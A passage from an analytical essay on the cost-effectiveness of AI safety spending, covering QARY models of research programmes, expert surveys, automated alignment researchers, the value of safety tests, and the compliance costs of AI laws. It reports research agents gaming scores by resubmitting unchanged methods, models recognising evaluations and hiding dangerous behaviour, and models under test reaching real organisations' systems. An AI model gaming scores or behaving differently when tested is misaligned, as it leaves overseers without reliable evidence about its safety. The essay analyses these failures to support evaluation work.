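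The modellers' baseline was a $500,000 grant that pays a scientist to study trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. They rated trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average, so one calendar year of work counts as 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs before adjustments. Discounting and a small productivity adjustment reduce this to 84. Funding a doctoral student for five years yields 8.7 QARYs, mainly because the job weight is 0.1 and students are about half as productive as they will be later.

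| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (scholarships and a ten-day course for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: doctoral student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: talented scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
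| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The best programme is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, which is a suspiciously wide spread. According to the table, a $5,200 social event produces almost twice as much research as a year of a brilliant scientist's time. The result comes from assuming that the event shifted several hundred people, many of them professors, very slightly towards safety topics. A reader of the published code calculated a gain of about half a research year per attendee and found that surprisingly large.

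The modellers got these inputs by asking people who had run the programmes what they thought participants worked on before and after taking part. They admitted that this was a weak method for such an important number and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

Each adjustment also changes the estimates substantially. The Trojan Detection Challenge yields 1,800 QARYs per million dollars if all participants are treated as identical. Accounting for its many engineers lowers that to 690, the relevance of the topic raises it to 5,500, and discounting, lower productivity and departures from the field reduce it to 390. The weight on relevance is purely a judgement. The modellers estimated that a similar contest on teaching AI systems not to seek power would yield 9,900 per million, because they rated that topic's relevance at 100. With the rating they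 gave trojans, the yield would be a tenth as large.

Even if the figures were right, a funder could not spend $5 million on conference socials. In the model, the social scales worse than the workshop, so a large budget would have to cover several programmes.

The modellers called this early attempt a starting point for discussion. The Center for AI Safety used the results when it evaluated its own programmes. The modellers also released the code and invited people with other views to publish rival models. Readers responded mostly with questions about the inputs. One asked whether the organisation had changed its spending because of the results, and whether it still used the approach.

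### When the research happens

In the models, a year of research loses 20 percent of its value for each year it is delayed. The modellers apply this discount because new research fields often grow exponentially, so an early researcher influences many later ones. Students now entering their third year of university would finish a doctorate in about eight years, when a year of research would be worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today.

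Others think that the most useful safety work will need more advanced AI systems to study. Somebody who values research 20 percent more for each year of delay would count the same distant year of research as 4.3 years today, about 26 times the earlier figure. The order of the programmes for professionals doesn't change with the discount rate, because they all affect research that starts soon, but the student programmes move up or down relative to them. Among the student programmes, the stipends lead at very low discount rates, and the student group, which includes doctoral students, moves from joint last to first as the rate rises.

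The modellers also considered a rate of 30 percent plausible. If all the research from the stipends came eight or more years from now, that rate would cut its value to about a third of the original estimate or less. By this rough calculation, the stipends would drop from 340 QARYs per million dollars to below 120, and would rank behind direct funding of a scientist instead of ahead of it.

### From research years to lower risk

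QARYs can be used to rank two ways of producing research, but not to rank research against a mandate, because the unit doesn't count the work of legislators or regulators. That comparison requires an estimate of how much a QARY lowers the risk of catastrophe, which the modellers chose not to make because it would need strong assumptions.

To be as cost-effective as malaria nets, research would have to lower extinction risk by one percentage point for roughly every $440 billion spent, the figure derived earlier. That would pay for 880,000 years of work by talented scientists at $500,000 a year. For example, 1,000 such scientists working for ten years would together have to lower the risk by 0.011 percentage points. That seems a small reduction for a field that hopes to solve the problem, though skeptics could reasonably object that the field may be working on the wrong systems or that developers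 may ignore its results.

Diminishing returns complicate the conversion further. In the models, each extra dollar spent on recruitment brings in fewer people, but their research has the same value however much research already exists. Discounting captures part of the effect, since later researchers join a more crowded field. A funder would still need to know how much the next research year lowers the risk, rather than the average one.

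Some safety research may also raise risk. For example, a better understanding of how abilities emerge can help developers build more capable systems. How much a given amount of spending reduces risk therefore depends on the research topic, as well as on how much work others have already done.

### Asking experts instead

In *Expert Survey*, a later project for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists directly what more money would achieve, rather than working in research years. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas, and 53 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.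 The second, on tractability, was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues then ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
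| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
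| Using weaker systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

Evaluation research ranked well above the more ambitious alignment research in the survey, mostly because respondents doubted that $10 million would advance alignment research very far. The results suggest that a funder with that budget should start with tests and monitoring, but they offer little guidance for a funder with $500 million and ten years.

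The exact order of the ranking deserves hardly any weight. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, usually their own, so the ranked scores came from different people. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably call the results directional.

The survey's importance score concerns solving an area completely, while its tractability score concerns making some measurable progress, so multiplying them doesn't give benefit per dollar. Connecting them would require respondents to estimate what share of the problem $10 million would solve. The survey also left out governance, so its ranking doesn't include regulatory mandates. Still, its question about an additional $10 million addresses marginal spending, which most lists of priorities don't.

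### When machines do the research

The respondents finished in March 2025, before AI systems could do much alignment research on their own, but by August 2026 these systems could do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

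Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small AI model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. A separate program hid one benchmark from the agents, and monitors rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. On all ten problems, a model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

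Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. The best machine method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent's AI model costs about $4 an hour in computing charges, while the human researchers earn $150 an hour.

The comparison is unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the machines' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck pushes it up. The machines' lead also depends a good deal on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. In its summary of the study, Anthropic emphasizes that machines closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception while human researchers closed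 20 percent, but the human figure is an average across proposals. The machines' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

An earlier experiment gives more reason for caution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that spent 800 hours on a way for weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones, at $22 an hour including training costs. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the agents' best method on one of its production models.

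In the August study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 ways to train an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best method closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten problems in the study, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

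A standard research year of 2,000 hours costs $300,000 at the human rate, compared with $44,000 at the machine rate of $22 an hour and $8,000 at the machine rate of $4. If human and machine hours count equally, $1 million buys 3.3 human years or between 23 and 125 machine years. The human rate and the $4 rate both leave out the cost of experiments, so the comparison is rough.

An hour of machine work can count for less than a human hour. The Center for AI Safety's models gave different jobs different weights, and machine work could have its own. At $4 an hour, machine research is the better buy if its weight is above 0.03, and at $22 the threshold is 0.15. The weight is probably well above both thresholds on problems with good benchmarks, but it may be close to zero on problems that nobody knows how to score, so an analyst would have to count research years separately for each kind of problem.

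Adding up machine years is also misleading because so much of the work overlaps. In the August study, 98 percent of the proposals for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea from the existing literature. A hundred more agents working on the same benchmark would mostly refine the same method. Funding students now for research that begins in eight years looks riskier too, because cheaper machines may be doing that work by then.

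Some costs don't fall with the price of an hour of research. People still have to build the benchmarks and check that a higher score reflects a real improvement. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the earlier study, Anthropic suggested that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluation rather than ideas. If so, cheap alignment research makes evaluation research more valuable, and some of the money previously needed for human researchers should go to evaluation.

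### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. In an invented example, a developer has a new model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model would cause a loss of $10 billion if it is dangerous, and holding it back would cost $2 billion either way.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous model would cause a $10 billion loss, and holding the model back would cost $2 billion. Without a test, the developer should release it, because the expected loss is 10% × $10 billion = $1 billion. Now add a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. It raises an alarm in 8% + 9% = 17 percent of cases. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 8 ÷ 17, or 47 percent, so the expected loss from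 release rises to $4.7 billion and the developer should hold the model back. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 2.4 percent and the developer should release it.

The expected loss is now 17% × $2 billion for the models held back, plus 2% × $10 billion for the dangerous ones that the test misses. That makes $0.54 billion. The test lowers the expected loss from $1 billion to $0.54 billion, so it is worth $0.46 billion, before subtracting what it costs to run. More generally, when release is the default,

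value = p × s × (L − H) − (1 − p) × f × H

where p is the chance of danger, s the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, L the loss from a dangerous release and H the cost of holding back. If the result is negative, the developer should ignore the test, and its value is zero.

| Test (invented figures) | Chance of danger after an alarm | Expected loss | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.00 billion | – |
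| Catches 30%, 10% false alarms | 25% | $0.94 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Catches 80%, 10% false alarms | 47% | $0.54 billion | $0.46 billion |
| Perfect | 100% | $0.20 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Catches 80%, but nobody acts on it | 47% | $1.00 billion | $0 |

With these numbers, research that raises detection from 30 to 80 percent is worth $0.4 billion for each such decision, or $8 million per percentage point. The $84 million budget for an equipped CAISI would pay for itself if it raised detection by 10.5 points in one such decision a year. Lowering the false alarm rate by a point is worth more, $18 million, because most models in the example are safe and each false alarm wastes $2 billion. A test with a 10 percent false alarm rate is useless if it catches fewer than 22.5 percent of dangerous models, because the right decision would be to release even after an alarm.

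A test's value depends as much on the decision it informs as on the test itself. If the chance of danger were below 3 percent, the 80 percent test would be worth nothing, because an alarm would still not justify holding the model back. The test is worth most, $1.12 billion, when the chance is 20 percent and, without a test, releasing the model and holding it back are equally good choices. Above 20 percent, holding the model back is the better choice without a test, and the test is useful because it allows safe models to be released.

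A test is also useful only if someone is willing to act on the result. A developer that expects to bear less than $2 billion of the $10 billion loss would release even a model it knew to be dangerous, so the test is worth nothing to the developer, although the public would benefit greatly if the developer acted on the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity tests, recommends designing an evaluation around the decision it will inform. It also describes how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. For example, an exercise meant to show whether a model can discover new software flaws may show only that it can exploit known ones.

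### Gaps in the tests

Real detection rates are mostly unknown. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, nobody discovered until after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how the detection rate depends on the available tests. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale. Let y be the model's true level, y* the level at which someone should act, and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at each level u. The chance of noticing that the model has passed the threshold is

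1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

When sensitivity is constant, the chance of detection simplifies to 1 − exp(−r × (y − y*)). The tests almost always miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold, and are more likely to catch it as it becomes more dangerous. The highest level the tests detect is therefore a lower bound on the true level.

The formula also gives stronger support for diminishing returns. At a fixed distance above the threshold, raising detection from 30 to 80 percent takes about 4.5 times the sensitivity. Doubling the sensitivity from there raises detection only to 96 percent, which adds $0.13 billion in the example above. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in ability doesn't go unnoticed for long. Their formula assumes that a model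 always fails tests above its true level, so it doesn't cover false alarms.

One important set of AI tests already has too few long tasks to measure the top of its scale reliably. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Results below 16 hours may also be too high. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human task times could lower the most capable models' results by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

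These tests can still inform a decision that depends on whether a model can do 10 hours of work. If the threshold is 40 hours, the tests have almost no sensitivity, because 40 hours is above their ceiling, and spending more on short tasks won't help. Longer tasks cost more to build, because METR pays skilled people to complete most of them first. If those people are paid $150 an hour, three attempts at a 40-hour task cost $18,000, and a hundred such tasks cost $1.8 million, which is trivial compared with the value of the test in the example. Time may be harder to find than money, since even running the existing tasks on a new model usually takes METR one to two weeks.

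### Models that recognise tests

A well-designed test can still fail if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 AI models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking them which kind each record was.

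To score the answers, Li and colleagues in effect paired each test with each real session and checked how often a model rated the test as more test-like. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The measurement is somewhat fragile, because the choice of questions changed the scores and models tended to classify sessions written by Claude as real use, whichever model was judging.

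A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and neither proves that it changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation company Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to elicit scheming. They also cite researchers who altered the internal signals linked to test awareness in several models and found that safety-related behaviour changed as well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

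In the example, a test that would otherwise catch 80 percent of dangerous models catches only 30 percent if five in eight of them recognise the test and hide the danger. Its value then falls from $0.46 billion to $0.06 billion. If slightly more than seven in ten hide the danger, the test is worth nothing. A model can also cause a false alarm by misbehaving because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

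At least one test has already lost its value this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The evaluator was right not to offer false reassurance, but whoever had to decide about the model was left with no more information than before the test.

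This makes research on realistic tests that models can't easily recognise look like a good investment, perhaps better than adding more tests of the existing kind. We can't work out how much better from the measured scores, because they don't establish how many dangerous models would hide.

### Damage from testing

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, AI models under test reached the systems of real organisations, so the costs of evaluation should include such accidents. If, for illustration, a test has a 5 percent chance of an accident that costs outsiders $100 million, the expected damage is $5 million. That is about 1 percent of the value of a test worth $460 million, and about 8 percent of the value of one worth $60 million. If nobody would act on the result, the test has no benefit to offset the expected damage.

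Some of the damage falls on organisations that never agreed to take part, so a tester that counts only its own spending will underestimate the cost. Giving a model access to real tools and networks makes a test harder for it to recognise but also makes an accident more likely, so funding for realistic tests should include the cost of containment.

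## What mandates cost

When a legislature requires companies to test their models and report the results, most of the cost falls on the companies, whose accounts outsiders can't see. Analysts have to calculate it from estimates of hours, wages and the number of companies the law covers. They have done this mainly for paperwork, which is the easiest part to count but probably the smallest for frontier developers.

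### Paperwork, safety measures and delay

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes administrative costs, such as preparing reports, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a safety standard. Substantive costs can be large. The paper cites estimates that extra quality requirements account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel in nuclear power plants.

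For a frontier developer, the equivalents would be tighter security for model weights, or safeguards that make a model more expensive to run. The American state laws leave these costs partly up to the companies, because each company writes the safety framework it must follow. A company can comply more cheaply by promising less, so the cost of such a law depends on how much companies continue to promise in their frameworks.

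Waiting for a required document can cost more than producing it. American federal agencies took an average of 1,675 days to complete an environmental impact statement, according to a 2014 government audit that O'Keefe and Frazier cite, and each statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million. If a $100 million project can't start until the statement is finished, and the money could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, the wait costs about $23 million, more than ten times the cost of a $2 million statement.

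Some products never reach the market at all. Their would-be users lose something too, but no company records that loss as a compliance cost.

### Fines and existing practice

Fines, like the fees in the earlier example of a reporting law, only move money from developers to the state, but the resources spent disputing a fine are a real cost. If a state fines a developer $1 million after each side has spent $200,000 on lawyers and experts, society has lost $400,000. The estimate should also include the resources companies use on precautions to avoid fines.

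Money that companies would have spent anyway does not count as a cost of a mandate. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) excluded such spending in a detailed estimate for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. One rule requires a link to the privacy policy inside a mobile app. CPPA (2024) began with 52,326 businesses, assumed that 43 percent have an app and that 65 percent of those lack the link, and allowed half an hour of a developer's time to add each missing link. The total is about $670,000. Including apps that already have the link would raise it to just over $1 million.

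The adjustment gets harder when existing practice means what the law already requires rather than what businesses do. The 2024 study applied a 30 percent discount to the cost of a cybersecurity audit only for businesses that already used a recognised security framework. In the final version, CPPA applied the discount to every business, on the grounds that existing law already requires all of them to take reasonable security measures. Based on the study's inputs, that change alone lowers the first-year cost of audits from $2.05 billion to $1.52 billion. A business without a framework still has to build one, but the agency now attributes that expense to the older law.

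That is defensible as long as the benefits get the same treatment, but here they seem not to have. When the agency narrowed the rules, it cut its estimate of their ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, yet raised its estimate of the benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion. It attributes the increase to reductions in cybercrime that accumulate over time, but that doesn't explain why narrower rules would prevent more cybercrime.

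A mandate's costs and benefits also depend on what companies would have done later without it. If a company that now publishes a safety framework voluntarily would have stopped in 2028, a duty to publish one has both a cost and a benefit from then on.

### California's estimate for risk assessments

The risk assessments resemble the duties in AI safety laws more closely than any other part of the California package. A business whose use of personal data poses a significant privacy risk must describe what it is doing and why, weigh the risks against the benefits, and report to the state. These businesses include those that let software make significant decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs or housing.

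Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sets out the official calculation. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the state's economists talked to people in industry and settled on 120 hours per business in the first year. They priced the time at $56.40 an hour, which is the simple average of the wages of an office assistant ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61). The cost per business is therefore

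120 × $56.40 = $6,768

Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law the rule would apply to, so the economists calculated three totals: $89 million if it applied to 25 percent of them, $177 million for 50 percent and $354 million for all of them. They used the average, $207 million, as the first-year cost. For later years they assumed 15 to 30 percent of that, or $31–62 million a year.

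Rinehart's objection to the averaging is reasonable. The CPPA study projects that nearly all businesses covered by the privacy law will need a risk assessment, so $354 million fits its reasoning better than $207 million.

But the count of 52,326 is probably much too high. It includes every small business in certain industries, on the assumption that each trades or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, which is an overestimate by the study's own account. If businesses with fewer than five employees never handle that much data, the count falls by about 21,400, to 30,900. At $6,768 each, the remaining businesses would spend $209 million, which is almost exactly the official average, but only because two doubtful steps happen to cancel out.

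The agency later removed some of the required contents. It assumed that this would save 10 percent of the hours and that 2 percent fewer businesses would have to comply, and it estimated that risk assessments would cost $621 million over ten years. The state gave the rules final approval on 23 September 2025, according to *California*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

Risk assessments are a small part of the package. CPPA (2024), in a form summarising the 2024 study, estimated the direct cost of all the draft rules at $3.5 billion in the first year and $1.0 billion a year after that, mostly because of the cybersecurity audits.

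### Asking language models instead

Rinehart suspected that the official hours were too low. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the time needed. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessments, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. In the table, the wage and numbers of businesses are the official ones, and only the hours differ.

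| Source of the hours | Hours per business | Cost per business | 25% of businesses | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 120 | $6,768 | $89 million | $177 million | $354 million |
| ChatGPT | 90–250 | $5,076–14,100 | $66–184 million | $133–369 million | $266–738 million |
| Claude and Grok | 400–580 | $22,560–32,712 | $295–428 million | $590–856 million | $1.18–1.71 billion |

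Claude's and Grok's estimates for the first year are 3.3 to 4.8 times the official total. The ratio is higher in later years, when the official estimate falls to 18–36 hours a year and theirs fall only to 150–240. Over ten years, the total is 282 to 444 hours per business on the official assumptions and 1,750 to 2,740 on theirs, about six times as many.

Wages could also raise the total. Many small businesses would hire a consultant, and Rinehart found a market rate of $148 an hour. At that rate, even the official 120 hours would cost $17,760 per business, or $929 million if all 52,326 have to comply.

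His ten-year totals are about ten times too high and need correcting before use. He puts the present value of the risk-assessment rule's costs at $4.4–7.0 billion, using the official assumptions and a 2 percent annual discount rate. But costs of $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each of the next nine have a present value of only $0.46–0.71 billion. The totals he derives from Claude's and Grok's estimates of hours, $47–74 billion, are too high by about the same factor.

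Rinehart's later estimates for AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, have a similar problem. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) gives $132,000 as the highest first-year cost for a developer and $8.3 million as the highest ten-year total. Even twice that first-year cost in each of the ten years would total only about $2.6 million.

### How far to trust either method

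Both methods estimate hours without records of the time businesses actually worked. The official economists at least asked people in the industry, although those people may exaggerate to discourage a rule or underestimate work they have never done. A language model asked to imagine a compliance officer draws on whatever its training data contained about similar rules. Claude and Grok learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence, and ChatGPT's range includes the official 120 hours. Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a rough check.

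The exercise is most persuasive about later years. All three models gave higher estimates of continuing work than the official study, whose 15 to 30 percent looks low for a duty that a business must repeat whenever it starts using personal data in a new way. The official 120 hours is still a reasonable starting point for the first year, with a range that extends to several times that number.

Official estimates of paperwork generally have a poor record. Rinehart describes a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, of 200 federal estimates. In 76 of them, the agency hadn't converted hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely checked the estimates once companies started filing the forms.

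Official cost estimates can be too high as well as too low, so multiplying every one by four isn't justified. There is also reason to expect forecasts to be too high, mainly because companies find cheaper ways to comply. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era limit on power station emissions, whose estimated cost fell well below the original forecast as renewable energy became cheaper. But the plan never took effect, so the lower figure is also a forecast rather than an actual cost.

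Averages also don't show how costs vary with firm size. In the AB 1018 exercise, most of the ten-year estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per company. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that. Rinehart's estimates assume one automated system per company, but a hospital network may have dozens. Surveying a few hundred businesses after their first year under the California rules would improve the estimates more than more forecasting would.

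### Rules for a few large developers

The number of companies a mandate covers affects its total cost far more than the hours each company spends complying. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train the most advanced models or own very large computing clusters. It expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated that they would spend 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 each. Trade associations replied that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, who was not an expert on frontier models, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even her highest figure implies a total of about $12 million for 15 companies, compared with $89 million in California's lowest scenario.

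Rinehart also ran his exercise on New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, before the state settled the final text. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work for a frontier developer in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. The California study assumes that the largest companies pay outside auditors $290 an hour. At that rate, the first year would cost a developer between $310,000 and $815,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the act's $500 million revenue threshold.

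If 15 developers each needed the full 2,810 hours, the total would again be about $12 million, slightly more than CAISI's yearly budget. The RAISE Act's paperwork would therefore cost about as much as public testing, at least in the first year. Adding the estimates for New York, California and Illinois would overstate the total, because a developer can reuse most of the same documents.

Dollar figures may understate the burden of compliance if it takes up time that people would otherwise spend on safety research. The 2,810 hours amount to 1.4 standard research years per developer, or 21 years across 15 developers. Lawyers and compliance staff can do much of the writing, so the loss of research time should be far smaller. But developers also need people to run the tests, and few can do that well.

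### The EU's duties as a share of investment

In December 2023, as EU negotiators approached the final round of talks on the AI Act, some governments wanted to exempt general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, responded with an estimate meant to show that the duties would be affordable. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the strictest text then under discussion, the European Parliament's Article 28b, and recommends even tougher rules. It puts the cost of compliance at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a model.

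The calculation for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations includes about €362,500 for internal evaluation, which takes five extra staff three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation costs €101,162, which allows for a 10 percent chance that the model fails and needs a second round. Documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling how the company develops and checks its models, add €360,000. Larger models take longer to evaluate and are more likely to fail the first time, but their compliance costs rise much more slowly than the investment in them.

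The Future Society counts the full cost of chips and other hardware as an investment in a single model, although a developer can reuse them. The last column below changes only that assumption, counting a quarter of the hardware cost as if each cluster trained four such models.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Share with a quarter of the hardware |
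|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 1.7% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.26% |

If compliance also cost ten times as much as The Future Society assumed, it would take up about 2.6 percent of the investment in the largest model and 10 percent for a model at 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's heavier duties now begin. Although The Future Society advocates for the rules, its claim that these costs are small is therefore well supported for the largest models. The claim is less certain for a company near the threshold, particularly one with a smaller staff than the calculation assumes.

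The estimate is for a draft of the Act, and it leaves out the costs of stronger security and of waiting. The duties in the final Act and its Code of Practice differ from those in Article 28b, so the percentages don't apply to them directly.

The Future Society took its documentation figures from the European Commission's 2021 impact study, which covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It cites €20,000–30,000 for the technical documentation of one system and about €330,000 for a quality management system. A company with one high-risk product would pay about €355,000 for both, or about €58,000 per product if it had ten under the same quality system. A medical device manufacturer that already has a quality system would spend much less, so an average across companies is a poor estimate of what any one of them would pay.

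### When waiting costs more than complying

The Future Society expects an outside evaluation to take one to three months, but its cost estimate counts only fees and staff time. Suppose a developer has invested €536 million in a model, which is the 10²⁶ case with a quarter of the hardware, and its cost of capital is 10 percent a year. Each month of delay then costs €4.5 million, more than three times the total compliance cost in the table. If the evaluators work while the developer is still preparing the release, there may be no delay.

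Lost sales could be much larger, but only part of them is a loss to society. If a month's delay costs the developer $50 million in profit, and $40 million of that goes to rivals because customers use their models instead, the companies together lose $10 million. Users also lose whatever the new model would have done better. If the delay applies to every developer, users have fewer alternatives and lose more, while less of the profit moves to rivals.

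For frontier models, how long a mandate delays releases therefore matters more than whether a report takes 1,000 or 2,800 hours. None of the hour-based estimates above accounts for this delay.

### Smaller companies and competition

Much of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one. In the California study, a cybersecurity audit costs $56,250 for a business with less than $100 million in revenue and $362,500 for one with more than $1 billion. The audit therefore costs 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a business that takes in $28 million, but less than 0.004 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. The California Association of Realtors warned that even the narrowed rules could cost a business tens of thousands of dollars, which is consistent with the agency's estimate that a small business would initially pay $6,058 to $36,950.

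Such costs can drive companies out of a market. According to a working paper cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, led about a third of the apps on the Google Play store to exit. Consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, also fell by about a third. Counting compliance hours would greatly understate this effect. A full comparison would also need to include the value of the privacy users gained, particularly if the apps that disappeared were careless with data.

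The result is a serious reason for concern about rules that apply to companies of every size. It applies less to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because their revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of the duties. Small AI companies could still suffer indirectly if large developers raise prices or release fewer models for others to build on.

Thresholds based only on computing power exempt fewer companies as computing gets cheaper. In 2023, when regulators first discussed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, training a model with that much computing cost roughly $100 million. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost $25 million five years later. The revenue threshold in the state laws helps keep smaller companies exempt. The EU's threshold, at a tenth of the computing power, protects them less.

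Critics of early regulation have a stronger argument in slower growth than in the cost of paperwork. Slower growth compounds, so a rule that slightly reduces innovation each year can eventually cost more than all the compliance work. Some also fear that American rules would help Chinese developers catch up, though O'Keefe and Frazier note that China regulates its own AI industry too. Nobody has measured either effect for the frontier laws. If a law requires about one employee's worth of paperwork from companies of this size, a large effect on growth would have to come from delay or from restrictions on what they can release.

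### When AI does the paperwork

Some of these costs should fall as AI systems become able to do compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other models, compile reports, track changes in the law and notify regulators of incidents. The two lawyers generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that cheap compliance would make the choice easier.

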